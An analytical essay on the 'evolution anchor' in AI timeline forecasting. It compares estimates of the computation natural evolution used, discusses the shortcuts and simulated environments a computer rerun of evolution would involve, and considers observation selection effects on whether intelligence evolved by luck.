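Cotra treated 10⁴¹ as a rough estimate. She wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and she gave the estimate a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with more weight on the low side. She also thought that engineers could improve on natural selection in fairly simple ways. But she left the middle of the range at 10⁴¹, which she called "an easy fudge", partly to make up for things she might have missed, such as the evolution of the cells that came before neurons.

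### Why Cotra gave the anchor only 10%

The evolution anchor was one of six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. The other five require less, with medians from about 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The highest of these is for a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation as a human brain and is trained on tasks whose results take months or years to appear. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that this much computation would be enough, and a 90% chance that evolution's total would be. The 10% difference is the probability she gave the evolution anchor. She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

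These weights are judgements, and Cotra says others could reasonably choose different ones. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the anchors "intuitively compelling guesses".

She thought evolution's total would probably be more than enough, mainly because neural networks had already learned so much with far less. Training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, took about 10²³ FLOP. The world's nematodes, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, perform that much in a hundredth of a second. If SGD were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which probably resembled tiny jellyfish. GPT-4's training used about as much computation as two seconds of evolution.

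If deep learning stalled, the 10% would be too low. The three hypotheses with the most weight, 65% in total, all assume that researchers can reach transformative AI by training larger versions of familiar neural networks. Cotra notes that all three could fail if SGD kept getting stuck on poor solutions however large the network. If a stall ruled out all five hypotheses that require less computation than evolution used, only the last two blocks of 10% would remain, so there would be an even chance that evolution's total was enough. This calculation is crude, because a stall might leave some of those five standing. A new method could still learn as efficiently as a child does, for example. Even so, someone can think the evolution anchor unlikely to matter today and take it seriously as a forecast if deep learning stalls.

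### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar estimate eight years before Cotra, based on the number of neurons in the world. They began with insects, which dominate the biomass of land animals. A 1952 estimate put the number of insects alive at about 10¹⁹. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small aquatic crustaceans, bringing the total to 10²⁵. The human population before agriculture had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

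The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends heavily on how detailed the model is. The simple model takes about 10³ FLOP/s per neuron, and the electrically realistic one about 10⁶. Models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron. A model that also represents the separate parts of each neuron takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, or up to about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

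Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of this activity in a single year. It would have to run a billion times faster than nature:

speed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹

They estimate 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range follows from their inputs, since 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ is 10⁴⁴, but the bottom does not. With the least demanding model, at 1 FLOP/s per neuron, the formula gives 10³⁴, a thousand times the published figure. To reach 10³¹, each neuron would have to use only 0.001 FLOP/s. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for simplified models twice.

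These figures are speeds, whereas Cotra's is a total. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range converts to a total of between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Correcting the low end raises it to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The choice of a one-year run affects only the speed, since a computer that ran for ten years could perform the same total at a tenth of the speed.

The corrected low end is only three times Cotra's estimate, although the two calculations count different animals. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so her 10,000 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. If Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons ran at that rate for her 10¹⁶ seconds, the total would be about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP, or 30 times her figure. They deliberately set the number of neurons high, so the real gap is probably smaller.

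The level of detail matters much more than the number of animals, accounting for ten orders of magnitude. Biology alone can't settle the right level, because it depends on which features of a neuron matter for intelligence. In a report for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra then worked, Joe Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to an old bridge, which has no answer until someone explains what the new bridge must have in common with the old one. Carlsmith found estimates for the human brain that ranged from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Deep learning has achieved a great deal with very simple artificial neurons, which is some reason to prefer the low end. A stall would weaken that reason somewhat, since one possible cause is that artificial neurons lack something important.

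### How much computation sunlight could have powered

Another approach starts from energy instead of counting animals, since any computation evolution performed needed energy, and nearly all of life's energy comes from the sun. Wolpert's *The Free Energy Requirements of Biological Organisms; Implications for Evolution* (2016) discusses how sunlight limits the rate at which all life on Earth can process information. Winfield's *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* estimates how much energy natural evolution used, as a way to think about how much energy it would take to evolve complex artificial life.

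The forecaster Ege Erdil, in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, used this approach to put an upper bound on evolution's computation. His calculation relies on Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which is the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 3 kelvins, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. Earth absorbs about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year and radiates nearly all of it back into space as heat. Dividing this yearly energy by the energy per bit gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.

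No real process could come close to this, so Erdil reduced the number in four ways, which Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out:

| Reason for the reduction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 10² to 10³ |
| Real physical systems use far more energy than Landauer's limit | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Evolution uses only a small part of Earth's energy | 10² to 10³ |
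| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvins, not 3 | 10² |

Together, these reductions divide the estimate by between 10¹⁰ and 10¹³. Erdil chose 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. The smallest reduction would give a total of 10⁴⁶ FLOP, and the largest would give 10⁴³.

One commenter on Erdil's post objected that comparisons with Landauer's limit are naive, because brains and chips are mostly wiring and use most of their energy moving signals along it. Erdil agreed that the bound was very loose. He said he had already allowed about five orders of magnitude for this, and that a loose bound is easier to justify when nobody understands the process well. The same commenter thought the evolution anchor deserved no attention, because anyone who relied on it would have failed to predict the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that the anchor is an upper bound, and that the growth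 of training computation by six or seven orders of magnitude over ten years was not strong evidence against a requirement of around 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being, assuming that a joule used by a human yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides Earth's energy by the energy needed for one FLOP. A brain that uses about 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP. Counting the whole body's 100 watts raises this to about 10⁻¹³ joules. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Ahuja and Schmidt got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10⁴⁰ from the body's. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

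These bounds appear to be too low by a factor of about a billion. Ahuja and Schmidt also give a best guess of 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP for the brain method. At 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per FLOP, this would use 1.8 × 10²⁴ joules, less than half of what Earth absorbs in a year. They describe the energy as a billion years' worth, so they seem to have left out the number of years. Their upper bound from Landauer's limit, 6 × 10⁴⁶, is also close to Erdil's figure for one year. Multiplying by a billion gives upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁹ and 2 × 10⁴⁹ FLOP, and best guesses of 9 × 10⁴⁶ and 2 × 10⁴⁶. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

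Their assumption that the human brain does more computation per joule than Earth as a whole does per joule of sunlight is also questionable. It is reasonable if only nerve activity counts, because most sunlight only warms the ground, the sea and the air. But living cells also process information when they copy and read DNA, and this may add up to far more computation than brains perform. The Santa Fe Institute notes that life on Earth as a whole computes orders of magnitude more efficiently, per unit of sunlight, than supercomputers do. If this molecular activity counts, the human brain may be no more efficient than the average for sunlight reaching Earth.

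At the brain's efficiency, the 10²⁵ FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate would take about 200 billion watts, less than two millionths of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. The energy method therefore gives no reason to lower her estimate, because far more energy was available than it requires. The method also doesn't show that the estimate is too low.

### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What it counts | Total as published (FLOP) | Total after checking (FLOP) |
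|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nerve activity, using nematodes | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Simulating 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ (converted from a speed) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| Erdil | Sunlight and Landauer's limit, with reductions | 10⁴⁵ (upper bound) | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Sunlight at a brain's efficiency | 6 × 10⁴⁰ (upper bound) | 6 × 10⁴⁹ |
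| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Sunlight at a body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ (upper bound) | 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

The estimates vary enormously, mostly because of differences in the computation needed to simulate a neuron and because the energy bounds are loose. About 10⁴¹ to 10⁴³ FLOP seems reasonable for simulating nerve activity with neuron models that need little computation. The larger totals are either upper bounds or include computation for biological detail that may be unnecessary.

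All of these estimates measure nerve activity or energy use rather than the work of finding a design. *C. elegans* lives for two or three weeks, so its nervous system performs roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP in a lifetime. Cotra's total therefore equals about 10³¹ worm lives. Natural selection depended on how many offspring each worm left, while almost all of the 10¹⁰ operations went into staying alive. Twice as many worms would have doubled the total without making a human brain any harder to design.

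Evolution worked by building on partial successes, not by trying every possibility. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. DNA has four letters, so even 10⁴⁰ creatures with a different sequence each could have covered every possible sequence only up to a length of 66 letters. The human genome has about three billion. Baum concluded that evolution can't have searched the possible genomes by brute force. The number of trials it takes to build on partial successes depends on how smoothly small improvements lead from one design to the next, which we can't learn from counting neurons or measuring sunlight.

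For this reason, 10⁴¹ FLOP could be far more than an engineer would need, or far too little. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly warn that the true figure for evolution might not apply to a future AI system. The total also omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, an objection Sempere (2022) raises in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. And it would be the same if evolution on a billion other planets had used as much computation without producing intelligent life.

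## What would a rerun on computers save, and what would it add?

An engineer who reran evolution would not have to copy all of it, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and much of it shaped other traits. But a computer would also have to supply things that already existed in nature, starting with a world for the animals to live in.

### What an engineer could leave out

Parasites and immune systems have evolved against each other without either becoming more intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom use this as an example of selection that an engineer could skip. In nature, better brains can also use more energy and take longer to mature, so a smarter animal may leave fewer offspring. Where predators or disease kill most animals young, they have little time to benefit from learning, and genes that improve it spread slowly.

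Evolution's search was also wasteful. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, and evolution can't use the effect of one mutation to predict that of a similar one. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though larger changes could lead to a much better one. An engineer could notice this and allow bigger changes for a while, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that selection always rewards small improvements.

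Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, since their size depended on what the habitat could support. Natural selection was also noisy, because luck has a large effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Suppose a mutation raises the average number of offspring by 1%, while luck makes individual results vary by about 100% of the average. The error in an average over n animals is 100%/√n, so it takes about 10,000 animals to bring the error down to the size of the effect. If a less noisy test cut the variation to 10%, 100 animals would be enough.

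Shulman and Bostrom decline to estimate the total saving, writing that for all anyone knows it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's total, these savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The last figure can't be right, because the K computer performed that many operations in one second in 2012, which would have been enough to evolve a human-level mind. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude makes sense only at the top of Shulman and Bostrom's own range, 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, which it would reduce to 3 × 10²⁶, or about 15 times what GPT-4 took to train.

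### Kokotajlo's virtual planet

Daniel Kokotajlo suggests more specific shortcuts in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). He imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016 and asks what AI developers could have built by 2020. The largest projects would have had 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. In one of them, which he calls Crystal Nights after a short story, developers rerun evolution on a virtual planet with realistic physics. They fill it with primitive creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds. Each creature's genome is a library of code, and parents exchange pieces of it when they breed. The simulation runs for a billion years of virtual time if necessary.

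A budget of 10³⁵ FLOP is a millionth of Cotra's total, so the project would have to be a million times as efficient as evolution. Kokotajlo proposes to get there as follows:

- The developers start with large-brained land animals instead of the simplest creatures.
- They make big brains cheap to run, and let creatures come back to life after dying or pass on parts of their trained brains to their offspring.
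- They stop useless contests such as the one for ever-larger antlers, raise the mutation rate, and step in when a species gets stuck.
- They reward intelligence directly, for example with monoliths that dispense food to any creature that solves a reasoning puzzle.

Kokotajlo gives an estimate only for the first shortcut, which he thinks would save at least one or two orders of magnitude. Cotra's total builds up at a steady rate over 600 million years, so skipping the first 90% of that time would save one order of magnitude. The rerun would then start about 60 million years ago, when mammals already existed, so someone would have to supply the mammals, and nobody knows how to write down the design of a mammal's brain. Leaving out most of the worms could save more, but the engineer would have to guess which animals mattered.

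Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, treats the choice of starting point as a trade-off. A search that starts from something like simple chemistry requires few assumptions but a great deal of computation. Starting later saves computation, but the designer has to specify more, and any of it could be wrong. Hannun proposes to choose the starting point S that minimises

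C(S) + T(S)

C(S) is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that point, and T(S) is the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence, both suitably scaled. By his rough judgement of complexity, the best starting point is the first large multicellular organisms, about a billion years ago. That is earlier than the first neurons, where Cotra's count begins, so starting there would not reduce her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

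The other shortcuts also have limits. Too high a mutation rate destroys good designs faster than selection can preserve them, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful. If offspring carry U new harmful mutations on average, the fraction with none is about e^−U, which is 37% when U is 1 but only one in 22,000 when U is 10. Kokotajlo also points out that people bred dogs much faster than wolves evolved in the wild. But breeders worked largely with genetic variation that wolves already had, whereas a rerun of evolution would have to produce new kinds of brain.

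A million-fold saving is plausible, since Cotra's total includes many animals that had little to do with human intelligence. But most of it would have to come from shortcuts whose value nobody has measured. Kokotajlo's 90% chance that transformative AI would appear in his scenario covers five projects together. Only one of them uses artificial evolution as its main method, and the other four rely mainly on neural networks or on simulating brains and engineering designs.

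### The genome anchor

Evolution adjusted the genome, which contains the instructions for growing a human brain, rather than adjusting the brain's hundreds of trillions of connections individually. In the genome anchor, Cotra supposes that researchers could do something similar with a model that has as many parameters as the genome has bytes (7.5 × 10⁸) but runs at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes this as a training process with a structure analogous to evolution's.

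The aim is to find a system that learns efficiently. Each trial therefore has to be long enough to show how well the system learns, and Cotra assumes about five years of simulated experience on average. With one trial per parameter, the total is

10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ trials ≈ 10³³ FLOP

Cotra's own formula for the number of trials is more complicated and gives a median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about thirty million times less than the evolution anchor.

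Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly build such a model. In ordinary networks, each parameter takes part in about 1 to 100 operations per step, but in this one it would have to take part in millions. Designing one might require understanding how the genome builds a brain. If it were easy, she argued, researchers would already be doing it to save money. A mouse's genome is also about as large as a human's. By the same reasoning, a model that used less computing power than a mouse's brain and learned new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only a little over $2 million to train, but nobody had trained one when she wrote in 2020.

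The low total also depends on gradients, the slopes that SGD follows, and Cotra warns that researchers might not be able to use them in this kind of search. They could instead estimate the slope by changing each parameter separately and measuring the result. In the worst case, this would take 7.5 × 10⁸ times as many trials and raise the total to about 2 × 10⁴² FLOP, more than the evolution anchor. If deep learning had stalled because SGD kept getting stuck on poor solutions, the genome anchor would probably fail too. The genome anchor would be more promising if deep learning had stalled for lack of sample efficiency, because the search is meant to find a more efficient way to learn.

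### A world for the animals

Cotra's total covers the animals' neurons but not the surroundings that made those neurons fire. Sempere draws a comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Its developers had to simulate a Go board as well as a neural network. Similarly, a computer can't simulate how a worm's neurons respond to soil without some model of the soil.

Ahuja and Schmidt took two of Sempere's examples and calculated how much computation it would take to run them for a billion years, which they rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. The recommended computer for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, for a total of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For a model of Earth's atmosphere, they used the peak speed of the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, and got 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is too high, because the machine needed only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of weather.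 The model used about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per simulated day, or 5 × 10¹¹ per simulated second, so a billion years of weather would take about as much computation as a billion years of Minecraft.

Both totals are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP, but neither world would be much use for evolving animals. The Minecraft computer simulates the surroundings of a single player, and the weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks about ten kilometres wide, so it contains nothing that a worm could crawl through or eat.

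*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, goes to the other extreme. The post argues that neurons have no special status in evolution. Selection acts on DNA, and what an animal's heart, gut or habitat does can affect its survival as much as what its brain does. A true upper bound would therefore include every molecule. The post assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to

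10²⁸ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁶⁰ FLOP

The published total is 10⁷⁰, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typing error. Even 10⁶⁰ is far too low for a real simulation of atoms, which has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, adding at least 15 orders of magnitude. Such a simulation will never be practical, but it's hard to see why intelligence would need one. An animal can't perceive individual atoms, and a rule that takes less computation can usually reproduce their combined effect on its life.

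Kokotajlo's reply to Sempere falls between these extremes. Cotra's nematodes together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, so an extra 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over Earth's surface of 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, that would provide about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres on a side would get nearly 10¹² FLOP/s, which he thinks is enough for very detailed physics.

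That leaves little computation for each worm. Cotra's 10²¹ nematodes average 200 million per ten-metre square, so each would get only 4,000 FLOP/s for its body and everything it touches. If the simulation updated 100 times a second, each update could use only 40 operations per worm. Kokotajlo acknowledges the problem and calculates that giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would raise the total to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. But he doubts that the worms matter much. If the simulation instead contained ten billion human-sized creatures, each would get about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

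| Simulated world | FLOP per simulated second | Total over 10¹⁶ seconds (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Weather model, at the computer's peak speed | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Weather model, at the computation it used | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Kokotajlo's planet | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A graphics card for each worm | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

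Nearly all of the 10²⁵ FLOP/s was for the worms' brains. Without the worms, ten billion animals with brains like a mouse's would perform only 10²² FLOP/s, and an environment that used 4 × 10²⁴ would take 400 times as much computation as their brains. So the environment is either too crude for the animals in Cotra's count or, with a smaller population, the main use of computation. The total for Kokotajlo's planet would still be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, below the evolution anchor. By his figures, a detailed world could fit within 10⁴¹ FLOP, but that wouldn't leave much room for the savings he hopes for elsewhere.

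Sempere also argued that the computers would constantly have to exchange information, because creatures and objects move from one square to the next, and that a world full of creatures that affect one another is harder to divide among many machines. Others in the discussion noted that the cost of simulating physics may fall more slowly than the cost of training networks, and that simple organisms process a lot of information outside neurons, for example in their immune systems. Kokotajlo eventually granted that the computation needed to simulate the environment might make the evolution anchor six orders of magnitude larger, but he gave the anchor so little weight that this hardly affected his forecast.

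The dispute is about how simple a simulated world can be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this question and gave up. Shulman and Bostrom expect an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than one that closely imitates nature. Deep learning's progress in mathematics and programming supports their view, since it relied on environments made of text and automatic checkers, which take very little compute to run. But this progress is weaker evidence about the messy, long-term work where a stall is most likely.

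### The space of possible brains

A search can find only the designs that its space contains. For example, an evolutionary algorithm that varies only the number and width of a network's layers will never find a network that grows new connections as it learns. But a space that includes every possible design is far too large to search, as the space of possible genomes was.

Jennifer Lin (2022), in *a review of the bio anchors report*, argues that nobody knows how to specify the space of designs that evolution searched. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, she points out that brains have a more complicated pattern of connections than the AI systems of 2020, with signals running both forwards and backwards. The rules by which a brain's state changes from moment to moment also seem more complicated, and its structure changes over a lifetime. A rerun would need a space that includes such designs, along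 with simulated bodies to connect the brains to their world. Lin thinks virtual reality is already good enough that building a simulated world would not hold up progress, though running it might take a large share of the computation.

Kokotajlo summarised the disagreement in a comment that Lin accepted as fair. The worry is that the brain may depend on a special design that current algorithms can't express. Engineers imitating evolution might then leave that design out of the search by mistake, or make the search so wide that even 10⁴⁴ FLOP wouldn't find it. By Kokotajlo's account, Lin thinks this is about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%. Kokotajlo himself considers even 5% generous, given how much AI has already achieved.

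A stall would weaken Kokotajlo's main reason for that low estimate. If years of larger networks and more data brought no further progress, that would make it more likely that familiar networks lack something important. Lin's 50% would then seem a better starting point than Kokotajlo's 5%, although a stall could also have other causes.

Engineers could respond by letting evolution improve the search space as well. Hannun recommends algorithms that start with working rules for reproduction and for turning a genome into a body, but let those rules evolve. The rules for building bodies evolved in nature, and many small genetic changes now produce animals that still work. An engineer would have less to specify correctly in advance, but the search would need more computation, and nobody knows how much.

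### Generations have to wait for one another

More machines can test more creatures at once, but children can't be tested before their parents exist. The time a rerun takes is therefore at least

running time = generations × simulated life × steps per simulated second × time per step

Cotra thinks that evolution improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting several months or years on average. If there were 300 million generations of one year each, and a simulated brain updated ten times a second, roughly as fast as a quick human reaction, one life would require 3 × 10⁸ steps. At a millisecond per step, a life would take about three and a half days to simulate, and the whole run would take three million years. Very small brains could run much faster, but even at a microsecond per step the run would take 3,000 years. To finish in ten years, each step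 would have to take about three nanoseconds, which is about the time light takes to travel a metre.

Adding more machines in parallel helps surprisingly little. If the offspring's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. A thousand times as many machines would therefore increase the best candidate's lead over the mean by only about half. Running a thousand times as many generations could build on a thousand times as many improvements. The AI researcher John Schulman, quoted by Ahuja and Schmidt, also considers many parallel computations far less useful than one long computation of the same total size.

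Minds evolving in real robots would have a perfectly realistic environment that nobody had to simulate, but they could evolve only in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important parts of evolution might then take millions of years.

The practical way to shorten a rerun is to use fewer generations and shorter lives. With a million generations and one-hour tests, the same millisecond steps would take about 14 months. Selection can be much stricter than in nature, so a rerun could plausibly need far fewer generations. Shortening the tests is riskier, because an hour may not be enough to show which of two creatures would learn more over a year. If long-term learning is what deep learning lacked when it stalled, the search would need long tests to select for it.

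### Is 10⁴¹ FLOP an upper bound?

Rerunning evolution on computers could take more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, although people often treat that figure as an upper bound on the grounds that evolution succeeded with that much and engineers should do no worse. Evolution also had a planet, a chemistry that could turn genomes into brains, and 600 million years, none of which comes with a computer that can perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave a 10% chance that 2020's methods would need more than that. She thought one could defend 25%, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50%.

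As an estimate of computation alone, 10⁴¹ FLOP seems more likely to be too high than too low. No engineer would simulate 10²¹ worms for 600 million years, and a smaller population would reduce the computation needed to simulate both the brains and their surroundings. A reasonable range might run from 10³⁵ FLOP, if Kokotajlo's million-fold saving works, to 10⁴⁷, if simulating the environment adds the six orders of magnitude he granted. This range assumes that the search space contains the right designs and that engineers can keep the generations short. If either assumption is wrong, more computation may not help.

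The shortcuts also weaken the original reason for trusting the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that once an engineer shrinks the world and its population, the estimate rests on speculation about what might be enough rather than on what evolution needed.

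## Was the evolution of intelligence on Earth a matter of luck?

Human intelligence evolved on the only planet whose history we know. This isn't good evidence that evolution reliably produces intelligence, because we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where it had failed to do so. Philosophers call this kind of bias an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with two extreme hypotheses, one that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence and the other that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

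The effect applies only to what observers need in order to exist. In slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably be living on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The presence of intelligence is not evidence in the same way, because observers need intelligence to exist.

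If intelligence evolved on Earth only through extreme luck, a rerun of evolution using the same 10⁴¹ FLOP would almost certainly fail to produce it. Engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets to succeed reliably.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly sampled from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves among. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal.

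Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. If intelligence is easy to evolve, 100 of the planets produce a civilisation. If it is hard, only one does. Under SSA, with civilisations as the reference class, we compare the share of civilisations that would observe that intelligence evolved on their own planet. That share is 100% on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. Under SIA, we multiply each hypothesis's probability by its number of civilisations, which gives 0.5 × 100 = 50 for easy and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for hard. The probability that intelligence is easy to evolve rises to 50/50.5, or 99%.

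Replacing the one-in-1,000 hypothesis with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis makes SIA's support for easy evolution almost impossible to outweigh. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who accepted SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was easy.

Shulman gives an example that makes SIA seem natural. A radio station flips a coin and calls one random telephone number if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Critics can reply that you would have existed whether or not the station called, whereas nobody exists before birth to find out whether they will be born. SIA also has consequences that many people find absurd. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely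 many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

Even under SIA, our observations limit how easily intelligence is likely to evolve. If intelligence usually appeared early and then spread through space, few civilisations would find themselves on an old planet in a galaxy that looks empty. SIA therefore favours worlds where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but slowly, or where civilisations almost never travel between stars.

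Some researchers think that our existence is informative even without SIA. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) builds on Whitmire's argument that the origin of life on Earth is evidence about how easily life starts, even though we already know that it happened. The usual reasoning is that, because we already know this, life on Earth has a probability of 1 whether life starts easily or not. But if you already know that a coin has landed heads ten times in a row, you can still compare the probability of that for a fair coin, 1 in 1,024, with the probability for a two-headed one.

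In the example with 1,000 planets, Whitmire's method would compare a 10% chance that a given planet produces a civilisation if evolution is easy with a 0.1% chance if it is hard. That favours easy evolution by 100 to 1, as SIA does. But the method treats Earth as if someone had picked it before anything evolved there, and we are asking about Earth only because intelligence did evolve there. The argument doesn't seem to settle the disagreement, because people can still disagree about whether to treat Earth this way.

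People who accept SIA therefore have little reason to worry that the evolution of intelligence took extreme luck. Under SSA the question remains open, and answering it requires evidence from parts of Earth's history that weren't necessary for observers to evolve.

### Clever animals outside our own line

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate visually and use tools. Corvids, the family of crows and ravens, separated from our line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some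 sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors.

The selection effect guarantees only that one line of descent leads to observers, not that other lines become intelligent too. Suppose a line that started from the worm had only a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a crow's level. Civilisations would still find that their own ancestors had reached it, but would almost never find that octopuses and crows had too. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that evolving fairly complex brains from primitive nervous systems was probably not exceedingly difficult.

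Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 strengthen the evidence from birds. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared how neurons develop in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have similar circuits for processing sights and sounds, but the neurons in those circuits form at different times and in different parts of the developing brain, which suggests that the two groups evolved the circuits separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group at Heidelberg found that birds and mammals still share most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other neurons, while many of the excitatory types have diverged. Advanced brains therefore seem to have evolved at least twice, using some of the same cell types.

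The traits that intelligent animals inherited from a common ancestor could still have depended on a great deal of luck. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so they might have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The common ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and look very different, yet all of them use proteins called opsins that the common ancestor already had. Counting how many times eyes evolved would miss this shared inheritance.

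Clever animals are also weak evidence about how hard the last step was, from a crow or a chimpanzee to a person. No other living species has taken it, and crow intelligence may not be the sort that scales up, just as a chess program can't be extended into a scientist. But the first species to reach human level may prevent others from doing so by becoming the dominant tool-user, and all our closest relatives in the human family are extinct. The absence of rivals is therefore about what we should expect even if the step was easy.

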